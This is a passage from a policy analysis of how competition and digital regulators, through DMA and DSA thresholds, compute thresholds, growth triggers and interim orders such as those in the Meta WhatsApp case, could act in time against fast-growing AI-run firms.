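Before language models were common, companies had already begun sending regulators more material to review. *Spamming the regulator* (Jugl, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) examined every complex EU merger case from 2005 to 2020. Merging companies hired more economic consultancies over time and submitted more consultancy reports per case, while the number of staff in the European Commission's competition department stayed flat or fell after 2009. The Commission has to consider every report, however weak, before a legal deadline. If it overlooks one, the companies may be able to overturn its decision in court, so officials might find it safer to approve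 the merger.

The evidence that companies do this deliberately is weaker. Jugl and colleagues expected them to submit reports at the most inconvenient moments but found no significant evidence that they did. The number of reports could also have risen because economics became more important in merger cases. But when Jugl and colleagues compared two similar cases in detail, they found that the quality of the reports had fallen as their number rose, which is harder to explain by the growing importance of economics.

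AI makes such reports much less work to write. Kingsley Napley (2026), a UK law firm, says regulators increasingly receive long, well-organised submissions that contain little new evidence. Some misquote the law or cite authorities that do not exist, and officials have to check them all. FTI Consulting (2026), a business consultancy, says the AI tools inside companies also produce emails, summaries and meeting notes that merger investigators may ask for. An AI-run firm would probably leave far more of these records than a human-run one. This could help investigators, since agents may write down discussions that human managers would have had without keeping a record.

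AI may already be adding to the work of courts and other public bodies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have increased the number or complexity of requests to government. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of US federal civil cases involving people without lawyers rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. By mid-2025, filings and other recorded events in the first 180 days of these cases were 158% higher than before capable language models.

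Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the rise in federal cases began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that financial hardship could explain much of it. The paper describes companies that use AI to file debt-collection cases in bulk as a greater concern. Bulk filing is closer to what an AI-run enterprise might do, since such an enterprise could sue its critics and rivals as cheaply as it answered regulators.

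*The New Pro Se* (2026) points out that courts may also adopt AI more slowly than the people suing, because courts have to follow purchasing rules and meet higher standards of reliability. Schmitz and colleagues think governments can stop most floods of requests, most quickly through measures such as fees and limits on how often someone can apply. These measures can shut out people who need help. A page limit for large companies would do less harm, while a fee would have little effect on a firm with billions in revenue. In the EU, any limit would also have to respect the firm's right to be heard. Jugl and colleagues want new rules that reward submissions for being useful rather than numerous, which would help human officials as much as their software.

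## Thresholds that apply before harm is shown

Officials can avoid much of this reading if a law applies as soon as a firm passes a numerical threshold. They then don't have to prove harm, so the firm has less to dispute.

Lawmakers who write a threshold have to choose what to measure and over what period, who reports the figure, what happens when a firm crosses the threshold, and whether the firm can contest the result before it has to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes choosing what to measure as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. The worry about an AI-run enterprise is its power over customers, rivals and governments. Nobody can measure that power directly, so a law has to use revenue, user numbers or computing power instead.

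### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) covers ten kinds of digital service, including search engines, social networks, cloud computing and virtual assistants. A company that provides one of them is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and its position is entrenched or soon will be. The law presumes each of these from numbers:

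- **Impact:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states.
- **Gateway:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- **Entrenchment:** those same user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

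A company that meets every test has two months to notify the Commission, which must designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. Once designated, the company has six months to comply. The first designations followed this timetable. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023, the Commission designated the first gatekeepers on 5 September, and their main duties began in March 2024. By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them.

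These companies had been very large for years, so the three-year condition caused no delay, but it would for a new firm. A young company can pass the market-value test after one good year, but it must meet the user test for three years. The table shows how much a firm would grow if it met the user test from the start of a financial year and used all the time the law allows.

| Step | Months since the start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
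|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three financial years pass | 36 | 512 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Firm notifies the Commission | 38 | 724 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Commission designates it | 40 | 1,024 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Firm has to comply | 46 | 2,896 | 14 | 3.8 |

The Google search case also took 46 months to get from complaint to liability ruling. The fast column is again an upper limit, particularly for user numbers, which can't exceed the population. The EU has about 450 million people, so a firm that began with 45 million users and doubled that number every four months would have signed up everyone after 13 months. Its duties would not begin for almost three more years, and its revenue and computing power could keep growing in that time.

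The duties restrict a gatekeeper's conduct but not its size. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere, or combine people's personal data across its services without their consent. Two other provisions come closer to limiting growth. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission about every planned takeover of a digital business, however small, which would expose a series of small purchases that merger review misses. The Commission can also order structural changes or temporarily ban further takeovers if it finds at least three breaches within eight years and the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position.

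Some duties also take years to have any effect. The Commission designated Google's Android system in 2023 but did not spell out how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants until 16 July 2026. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, almost four years after the designation.

The DMA's main weakness in regulating AI-run enterprises is probably its scope, because it applies to services that connect businesses with their customers. An AI-run enterprise that did accounting or ran factories would not be a platform, so it could become the largest firm in Europe without being a gatekeeper.

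### How ChatGPT crossed a threshold

No stand-alone AI assistant was a DMA gatekeeper by December 2026. But on 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks from online services. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) described this as the first such designation of an AI chatbot.

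The DSA's threshold is simpler than the DMA's. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that a search engine qualifies for the strictest rules once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that its provider must publish the figure at least every six months. We can therefore track the growth of ChatGPT's search feature as it approached and passed the threshold. The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Euronews (2025), the fourth from Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

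| Period ending | Average monthly EU users | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | – |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 2.7 months |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 3.9 months |
| March 2026 | about 159 million | 15 months |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 27 months |

In 2025 ChatGPT was growing at the rate of the fast scenario. One report put it just below the threshold, and the next, which OpenAI published in October 2025, put it at more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later and gave OpenAI four months to comply, so the duties begin in January 2027, about 14 months after the second report.

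Officials were sure of the number but still had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. A Commission source told Agence Europe, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it can send people to a website, and that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* describes the decision as a sign that the Commission will apply the law to new kinds of service. The next AI assistant may therefore be designated sooner.

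The delay mattered less than it could have because growth slowed sharply. The number of ChatGPT search users grew only 54% in the year after September 2025. The new duties also do little to limit OpenAI's size. They require the company to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

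Because the DMA also covers search engines, Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could plausibly become a gatekeeper next, though the test is harder to meet. Based on the user figures above, 2025 would be its first qualifying year. The presumption could then apply only after the end of 2027, and the duties would begin around November 2028, six years after ChatGPT's launch.

The Commission had a chance to shorten this wait in its 2026 review of the DMA. Many of those it consulted wanted the law to cover AI more fully, but the Commission decided that the law did not need revising. The European Commission's *DMA Review* page says the criteria for designating gatekeepers "will not be amended". The Commission will instead assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the DMA defines as software that handles requests or tasks and, in doing so, gives access to other services.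 An AI agent that books hotels and orders groceries seems to fit that definition well. To cover a service that fits none of the ten categories, the Commission would have to investigate for up to 18 months and then propose an amendment to the law. The first gatekeeper duties under the DMA took effect 39 months after the law was proposed.

### Designation by judgement

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds. It did this with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their lasting lead and the cost of switching away from them. The Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025 and designated both services on 8 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission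 designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It missed the law's 12-month target by three weeks. The companies have six months to comply, so the whole process will take almost 19 months.

The same procedure allows the Commission to act against an emerging gatekeeper, whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. This comes closest to a rule for fast-growing firms because it removes the three-year wait. The Commission may impose only some of the usual duties, and only those needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. An emerging gatekeeper that grew by offering a better service could keep doing so. The procedure would still take about 18 months, long enough for the fast firm to grow 23-fold.

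Since 2021, section 19a of Germany's competition act has allowed the Federal Cartel Office to declare that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The office makes this judgement without numerical thresholds, weighing factors such as the company's finances, its access to data and its presence in related markets. This approach suits an AI-run enterprise with a modest share of many markets better than ordinary monopoly law does. The first five companies designated were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Alphabet's designation took about seven months and Apple's about 21. Designation doesn't prohibit anything by itself, so the office must then issue a separate order against particular conduct.

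The UK's version, strategic market status, combines a turnover threshold with a judgement about market power. Only a group with more than £25 billion in worldwide turnover or £1 billion in UK turnover can qualify. The CMA then has nine months to decide whether the group has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, looking at least five years ahead. The regime began in January 2025, and that October the CMA designated Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. Designation lasts five years, but the CMA has to consult before it imposes specific requirements, and Goodwin describes the regime as reaching that stage only in 2026. In the fast scenario, a firm would grow almost fivefold during the nine-month investigation alone.

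### Thresholds written for AI

AI laws base thresholds on the computing power used in training because developers plan it in advance, so a threshold can take effect before the model exists. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

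California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserves its strictest duties for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue doubled every four months could take in just under $500 million in 2026 and almost $4 billion in 2027, and still count as a smaller developer until January 2028.

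Neither law would apply directly to most AI-run enterprises. An enterprise that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI does no training, so it stays at zero on this measure however large it becomes. The laws' duties would fall on its supplier and concern the safety of the model rather than the growth of the supplier's customers.

A threshold set at a fixed number of calculations also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, training grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations in 20 months, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. Defenders answer that lawmakers can change the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says it should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems,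 and notes that only a few companies can train such models, once or twice a year. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, while California officials can only recommend changes to the legislature.

A relative threshold would adjust automatically as companies grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers could set a relative threshold for companies too, for example by covering the 50 with the most computing power. Someone would have to keep the ranking current, and companies could not be sure in advance whether they would be covered.

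### Two automatic devices

US banking law leaves officials much less to decide than the measures described so far. In 1991, after regulators had allowed many failing savings institutions to stay open, Congress created a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five groups by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. A bank that falls into the "undercapitalized" group must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until its regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally may not increase its average assets from one quarter to the next. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless officials agree that another course would work better.

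The limit on assets is a rare example of a law that stops a private firm's growth without a trial. But the system did not prevent heavy losses in the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that every failed bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as losses at failed banks that had not gone through it. Regulators thought the process had encouraged banks to hold more capital and made closures more orderly, effects that would not appear in the loss figures.

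The trigger was the weak part, because a bank's reported capital usually falls only after its loans have gone bad, so the mandatory steps start late. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed. A rule that restrained AI-run enterprises once they had a large market share could also take effect too late, since market share tends to rise after a firm has gained the customers, money and computing power that make it hard to challenge.

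Stock exchanges act much faster. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops across all US stock markets for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the rest of the day. These circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020 without any official having to decide. They can work within seconds because the exchanges track every price in real time. A mistaken halt does little damage, since trading resumes soon afterwards.

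A badly chosen threshold can cause the behaviour it was meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced stock-market circuit breakers that halted trading after moves of 5% and 7%. The thresholds were so close together that many investors apparently rushed to sell before the second halt. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the system. A firm close to a size threshold might similarly rush to complete takeovers before the duties began.

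Unlike a share price, a company's revenue is known only once the company calculates it and reports it weeks later, and stopping a business for a day can hurt its customers. For an AI-run enterprise, the nearest equivalent to a share price is the computing power it rents, which its supplier already meters for billing. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud providers with very large computing clusters to report them. Lawmakers could go further and require a provider to stop an enterprise from renting more computing power once it passes a set amount, until the enterprise has filed a report. This limit would take effect within minutes, keep existing services running and be easy to reverse. But an enterprise could rent from several providers at once, so an official body would have to add up the amounts.

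### Triggers based on growth rate

A size threshold treats a firm that took 50 years to reach $10 billion in revenue the same as one that took two years. A growth-rate trigger would pick out the second firm while it was still small. Because tiny firms often double by chance, the trigger also needs a minimum size. For example, a law could start an eight-month process for any firm whose annual revenue has at least doubled in the past year and now exceeds $1 billion.

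Measured by its run rate, Anthropic would have met this growth test in December 2024. At its average 2025 growth rate, its run rate would have been about $4 billion when the process ended. A plain $10 billion threshold would have started the same process in early 2026. That process would have ended in about September, when Anthropic's run rate was $68 billion, 17 times as high as under the growth test.

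A growth-rate trigger would also have caught companies that posed no threat. Limiting Moderna's growth in 2021, for example, could have slowed the supply of its vaccine and led to more deaths. The trigger should therefore start with a low-cost requirement, such as monthly reports. The US deposit insurer already uses a mild version, charging established small banks a higher premium if their assets grow by more than 10% in a year.

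The slow firm would escape, since its revenue rises only 41% a year. So would a firm that deliberately held its growth to 99%, which is very close to the middle scenario. Lawmakers could lower the required growth to 40%, but the rule would then cover many more ordinary companies. It makes more sense to keep a size threshold as well and apply whichever rule a firm meets first.

Growth also slows, sometimes just after a firm becomes important. In about a year, ChatGPT search went from doubling every four months to doubling every 27 months. If its duties had depended on its current growth rate, they would have lapsed by the time it had 185.6 million users. A firm that meets the growth test should therefore keep its status for several years, as it does in the UK.

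Officials could instead project each firm's growth to the end of the process and act if the result exceeded a limit. This avoids guessing a single doubling time for all firms, but recent growth is a poor guide to future growth. Projecting Anthropic's second-quarter growth eight months ahead would have given quarterly revenue of about $125 billion, but that growth slowed sharply just afterward.

### False alarms, gaming and stale data

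The DMA deals with false alarms by letting companies contest the presumption. Microsoft did so successfully for Bing, Apple for iMessage and Samsung for its web browser, according to the European Commission. If a company's arguments clearly call the presumption into question, the Commission can open an investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. Correcting a designation afterwards can take longer. Meta asked the Commission in March 2024 to remove Marketplace's designation, and the Commission agreed in April 2025.

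ICLE objects more broadly that people join a social network because their friends use it, but gain little directly from other people using the same AI model. Forty-five million users may therefore be a much weaker sign of lasting power for an AI assistant than for a social network. This is a good argument against imposing heavy duties based on one year's numbers, and the best defence of the three-year condition, which gives a temporary success time to fade. But that condition also makes the DMA too slow for the fast firm. Lawmakers can avoid part of this trade-off by imposing light duties early and heavier ones later, as the emerging-gatekeeper rules partly do.

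A firm may also try to stay below the threshold. If it does so by growing less, the threshold has restrained it without any enforcement. But it could instead split itself up on paper, which would be easy for an AI-run firm because its agents could manage a hundred small companies as readily as one large one. The European Union's DMA forbids a company to divide its services to avoid the thresholds, and it counts all businesses under common control together, whatever their legal form. However, control means decisive influence over a business, and a hundred companies with separate owners, all run by copies of the same agents, might act as one without meeting that definition.

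False reporting is harder to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for computing power and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer could spread its training across several reporting boundaries, or train a small model to copy a large one. Revenue is easier to check, because auditors, banks and tax authorities see it too.

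Even honest figures can be badly out of date. The DSA uses a six-month average. For a service that doubles every four months, that average is only

(1/6) × ∫₀⁶ 2^(−*t*/4) d*t* = 0.62

of the current number of users. If the average falls just short of 45 million, the service already has about 72 million users. By the next report, six months later, it would have about 205 million, or four and a half times the threshold.

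The obvious solution is more frequent reporting. An AI-run firm whose agents keep its accounts current could report monthly at little cost, and even the fast firm would grow only 19% between reports.

### Which designs would act in time

The next table shows how much a firm would grow between passing a threshold and facing its first duty. The EU rows use the periods worked out above, with the cloud row starting when the investigation opened. The other two rows are hypothetical. One adapts the bank rules to ordinary firms and assumes a quarterly report arrives a month after the quarter ends, so up to four months could pass. The second combines monthly reports with an automatic pause in extra computing power.

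| Design | Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, by numbers | 46 months | 2,896 | 14 | 3.8 |
| DMA, by judgement (cloud services) | 19 months | 27 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| DSA (ChatGPT) | 14 months | 11 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Bank-style limits, quarterly reports | 4 months | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Automatic pause, monthly reports | 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

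In the earlier example, the market tips when a firm's share reaches half. If the firm passes the threshold at a tenth, its duties have to begin within about 9 months for the fast firm, 28 for the middle one and 56 for the slow one. All five designs would bind the slow firm in time. The DMA's numerical thresholds would bind the middle firm too late, but the DMA's discretionary route and the DSA would bind it in time. Only the two hypothetical designs would bind the fast firm in time, and it would have to pass the threshold before it dominated anything, when officials would have the least evidence that it was dangerous.

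Even if they had applied in time, the DMA and DSA duties would have left all three firms free to keep growing. Of the laws compared here, only the bank rules automatically limit a firm's size, and banks already need a licence and have depositors insured by the government. Legislators would find it much harder to justify such a limit for a profitable company that had broken no law. A monthly reporting duty would be easier to pass, and officials would at least know which firms to watch.

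## Interim orders while a case is pending

A monopoly case can take six years or more, but an interim order can make the firm stop the suspected conduct within months, or even days, while the case continues. A recent example is the dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. After Meta announced that it would shut rivals out of the app, Italy's competition authority took 68 days to order Meta to give them access, and the European Commission took 237 days.

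### What an authority has to show

The European Commission can issue an interim order without asking a court. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out the two conditions in EU law. There must "at first sight" be an infringement of competition rules, and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Harm is irreparable if the final decision would come too late to undo it. The Commission therefore needs less proof of an infringement than for a final decision, but it also has to predict what would happen without the order.

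*Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that an earlier decision against the chip maker Broadcom confirmed that interim orders can also address predicted harm from gradual changes in a market. This matters for fast-growing firms because markets often tip gradually.

In the United States, a judge has to issue the order. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. A temporary restraining order requires much the same showing, but a judge can grant one within hours, and in an emergency without hearing the other side. An order granted without hearing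 the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time.

The FTC faces an easier test when it sues under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The judge considers how likely the agency is to win and weighs the interests of the public and the company. Courts have generally not made the agency prove irreparable harm. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labour board must meet the ordinary four-part test, and companies have since argued that the FTC should have to as well.

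US judges can act within days. When the FTC tried to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard in June 2023, it got a restraining order one day after asking, though the judge refused a preliminary injunction four weeks later. When Epic Games asked for a restraining order against Apple in August 2020, the judge stopped Apple within a week from cutting off Epic's access to software tools. The judge did not make Apple put the game Fortnite back in its store, because Epic had caused the game's removal by breaking Apple's rules. Preliminary injunctions take longer when both sides need to gather evidence. The FTC waited more than nine months for its injunction against the merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons.

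The US government seldom asks for interim orders in monopoly cases, but it did against Microsoft. In October 1997 the DOJ accused Microsoft of violating an earlier settlement by making computer makers take its browser along with Windows 95. The judge issued a preliminary injunction 52 days later. In June 1998 an appeals court overturned it, partly because Microsoft had not received proper notice that the judge was considering one. By then the DOJ had filed its larger monopoly case and asked for another preliminary injunction. The judge combined the hearing on that request with the trial, which helps explain why the trial began so quickly.

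### How Italy reopened WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. AI developers could use it too, so people could message ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the app. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main product on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, though other businesses could still use AI for tasks such as taking restaurant orders. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026, when Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, became the only general-purpose one on the app.

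Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, already had an open case about how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It interviewed OpenAI five days after the announcement and Meta two days after that. On 25 November it added the new terms to its case and began a procedure for an interim order. Meta filed its written defence on 5 December and appeared at a hearing on 16 December, and the authority issued its order on 22 December, 27 days after the procedure began (AGCM 2025).

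Meta argued that WhatsApp's systems could not handle the volume of messages from AI assistants and that carrying them made no economic sense. The authority replied that Meta had given no evidence of a technical problem. Rival assistants sent less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion messages that WhatsApp carries each day, and the same systems still handled Meta AI. OpenAI had also offered to share the costs, without success.

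The authority had to explain why a final decision would come too late. More than 80% of Italians use WhatsApp, far more than use any other messaging app. Some start-ups, such as Interaction, had built their whole product around messaging. Interaction's assistant, Poke, works inside apps like WhatsApp and iMessage. An assistant also becomes harder to leave as it collects information about its user. The authority quoted Meta's chief executive, who had told investors that personalisation would set assistants apart "once an AI starts getting to know you". If Meta AI were the only assistant on WhatsApp for the length of a full case, it would learn from millions of people whom its rivals could not reach there.

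This reasoning is convincing for a company like Interaction but weaker for OpenAI, which clearly had other ways to grow. The number of EU users of ChatGPT's search feature grew by about a third in the six months to March 2026, even though the ban began in that period. OpenAI did tell the authority that WhatsApp reached people its other channels did not, including those with less experience or poorer access to technology.

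The Italian order was also narrow. It made Meta suspend the new terms where they affected Italy. The authority considered a second measure, on the further integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp, but did not think it necessary while the case was pending.

### The Commission's 237 days

The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy. On 9 February 2026, it sent Meta a statement of objections and said it intended to impose interim measures.

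Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. Dataconomy reports that the fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At those rates, a user who received ten replies a day would cost an assistant's developer about €15 to €40 a month. Few developers could afford that for users who pay nothing. Meta had started charging a similar fee in Italy on 16 February, less than two months after the Italian order.

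The Commission now had to examine the fee as well as the ban. On 15 April it sent Meta a supplementary statement of objections, in which it concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban and extended the case to Italy. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) lists a hearing on 5 May and the interim order on 9 June. The order came 97 days after Meta's offer, so about two-fifths of the 237 days fell after Meta changed its policy.

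An AI-run enterprise could take advantage of this by having its agents rewrite contracts and prices every week, and officials might have to send new objections and allow a new reply each time. An authority could avoid some of the delay by ordering the firm to restore its old terms, as the Commission eventually did, instead of prohibiting each new version.

The order required Meta to readmit rival assistants within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. It lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly revenue and impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. On Meta's 2024 revenue of €152 billion, these limits would be about €15 billion and €21 million a day.

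Meta had restored free access before the order. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) records that it stopped charging AI developers in the EU on 13 May, eight days after the hearing. Meta had offered one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The threat of an order therefore had some effect, but Meta could have resumed charging when the month ended. Existing assistants went without free access for 118 days in most of the EU, and newcomers for 210 days.

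The Commission published the decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access. Meta had appealed to the EU's General Court by August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*), and the appeal was still pending in December. An appeal does not suspend a Commission order unless the court grants a suspension, so Meta has to comply in the meantime.

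Meta is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Act also allows interim measures, but only against an apparent breach of the duties it lists. Steptoe points out that none of those duties covered this case. The closest one requires Meta to open WhatsApp to other messaging services, not to AI assistants. The Commission therefore had to use ordinary competition law.

### Four orders against the same conduct

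Brazil and Turkey also ordered Meta to admit rival assistants.

| Authority | Date of order | Days after Meta's announcement | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 22 December 2025 | 68 | Free access since 13 May, after a three-month fee |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | 89 | Access since 11 March, but for a fee |
| Turkey | 5 June 2026 | 233 | Free access since 15 October |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | 237 | Free access since 13 May |

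The Commission took much longer than Italy, although they apply nearly the same legal test. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the delay mainly to procedure. The Commission follows largely the same steps for an interim order as for a final decision, with access to the evidence, written replies and a hearing. Italy gave Meta these opportunities too, but within four weeks. The AGCM also had a head start from its earlier investigation, and it only had to consider the ban, because the fee did not exist yet.

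Italy acted quickly but achieved only part of what it wanted. Its order kept WhatsApp open to rival chatbots in Italy when Meta's ban on them took full effect elsewhere, but Meta began charging their providers a month later. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026) reports that the January ban had already led OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft to discontinue their assistants on WhatsApp. The AGCM lost its power to continue its investigation when the Commission extended its own case to Italy in April, and the AGCM closed the investigation in June.

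Courts can interrupt interim orders. In Brazil, a federal court suspended an order against Meta ten days after the competition authority, CADE, issued it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*. CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order on 4 March and gave Meta five days to comply. The same federal court then reversed its decision, finding that suspending the order could do more harm to competition and consumers than keeping it, according to minutes published by CADE.

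Meta readmitted rivals in Brazil but charged them a fee, and CADE did not accept this as compliance. On 23 April its tribunal confirmed a fine of 250,000 reais a day, or about $50,000. MLex reports that a court in São Paulo suspended the fine six days later and told the two sides to negotiate. The fine would be about 0.01% of what Meta earns in a day. The EU's maximum daily penalty is more than 400 times as large, which may help explain why Meta stopped charging in Europe but not in Brazil.

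Turkey's authority gave Meta one month to comply, but Meta lists access there as starting on 15 October. That is more than four months after the order and exactly a year after Meta announced the ban.

Meta's terms now allow rival assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it. Meta lists 32 countries, and the ban still applies to users everywhere else.

### How much a firm grows before the order

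The next table uses the growth formula to compare Italy's order, the Commission's order and the start of free access in Turkey.

| Time since the announcement | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 days (Italy) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 237 days (European Commission) | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 365 days (Turkey) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

All three delays are far shorter than a monopoly lawsuit, but the differences between them still matter for the fast-growing firm. It would be only 50% larger by the time of an order like Italy's, so shortening the procedure from eight months to two would help a great deal.

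An excluded rival can fall behind by the same factor. Suppose two assistants begin with equal numbers of users, and an exclusion stops one from growing while the other continues. If the other doubled its users every four months, the excluded assistant's share of their combined users would fall from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 3.85), or 21%, after 237 days. Over the same period, its share would fall to 39% if the other doubled every year and to 44% if it doubled every two years. After 68 days, the excluded assistant's share would still be 40% even if the other doubled every four months.

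The calculation overstates the effect on most of Meta's rivals, because existing assistants could stay on WhatsApp until January and many had their own apps. It is closer to the truth for a start-up that depended on WhatsApp and had planned to launch there in late 2025. Such a company could not launch at all, and restoring the old terms would not make up for the lost months. Its investors might also have put their money elsewhere in the meantime.

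### Two earlier EU orders

The Commission had used this power only once before under the current law, which took effect in 2004. That case was against Broadcom, which makes chips for television boxes and internet modems. Broadcom's contracts with six large customers included terms that encouraged them to buy only from Broadcom. The Commission opened its case in June 2019, and 112 days later, in October, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying those terms. According to PPC Land, the case ended in a settlement under which Broadcom gave up such terms for seven years. The settlement came about a year after the interim order, so the order bound Broadcom for most of the case.

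In a still earlier order, in 2001, the Commission told IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license the structure of its database to competitors. The court suspended the order within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), another law firm's note, suggests that this defeat helped discourage the Commission from issuing interim orders for almost two decades.

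Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called the Broadcom order "a sign of things to come" and said she did not expect to wait another 18 years for the next. The next order came almost seven years later. In between, the Commission opened several cases against large technology companies without using the power, so the rarity of interim orders is one cause of delay. A firm can't rule out an early order, but it has little reason to expect one given the Commission's record.

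That could change if Meta loses its appeal, because the Commission would have a court ruling to rely on in the next case. In February 2026 the Commission was preparing to revise its procedural law, and Norton Rose Fulbright expected it to propose cutting steps rather than making the legal test much easier. The Commission could replace the hearing with a written procedure in the most urgent cases. Houthoff thinks a defeat for the Commission would strengthen the case for reform, while a victory might suggest that its existing powers are enough.

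### The objection that authorities act before they know

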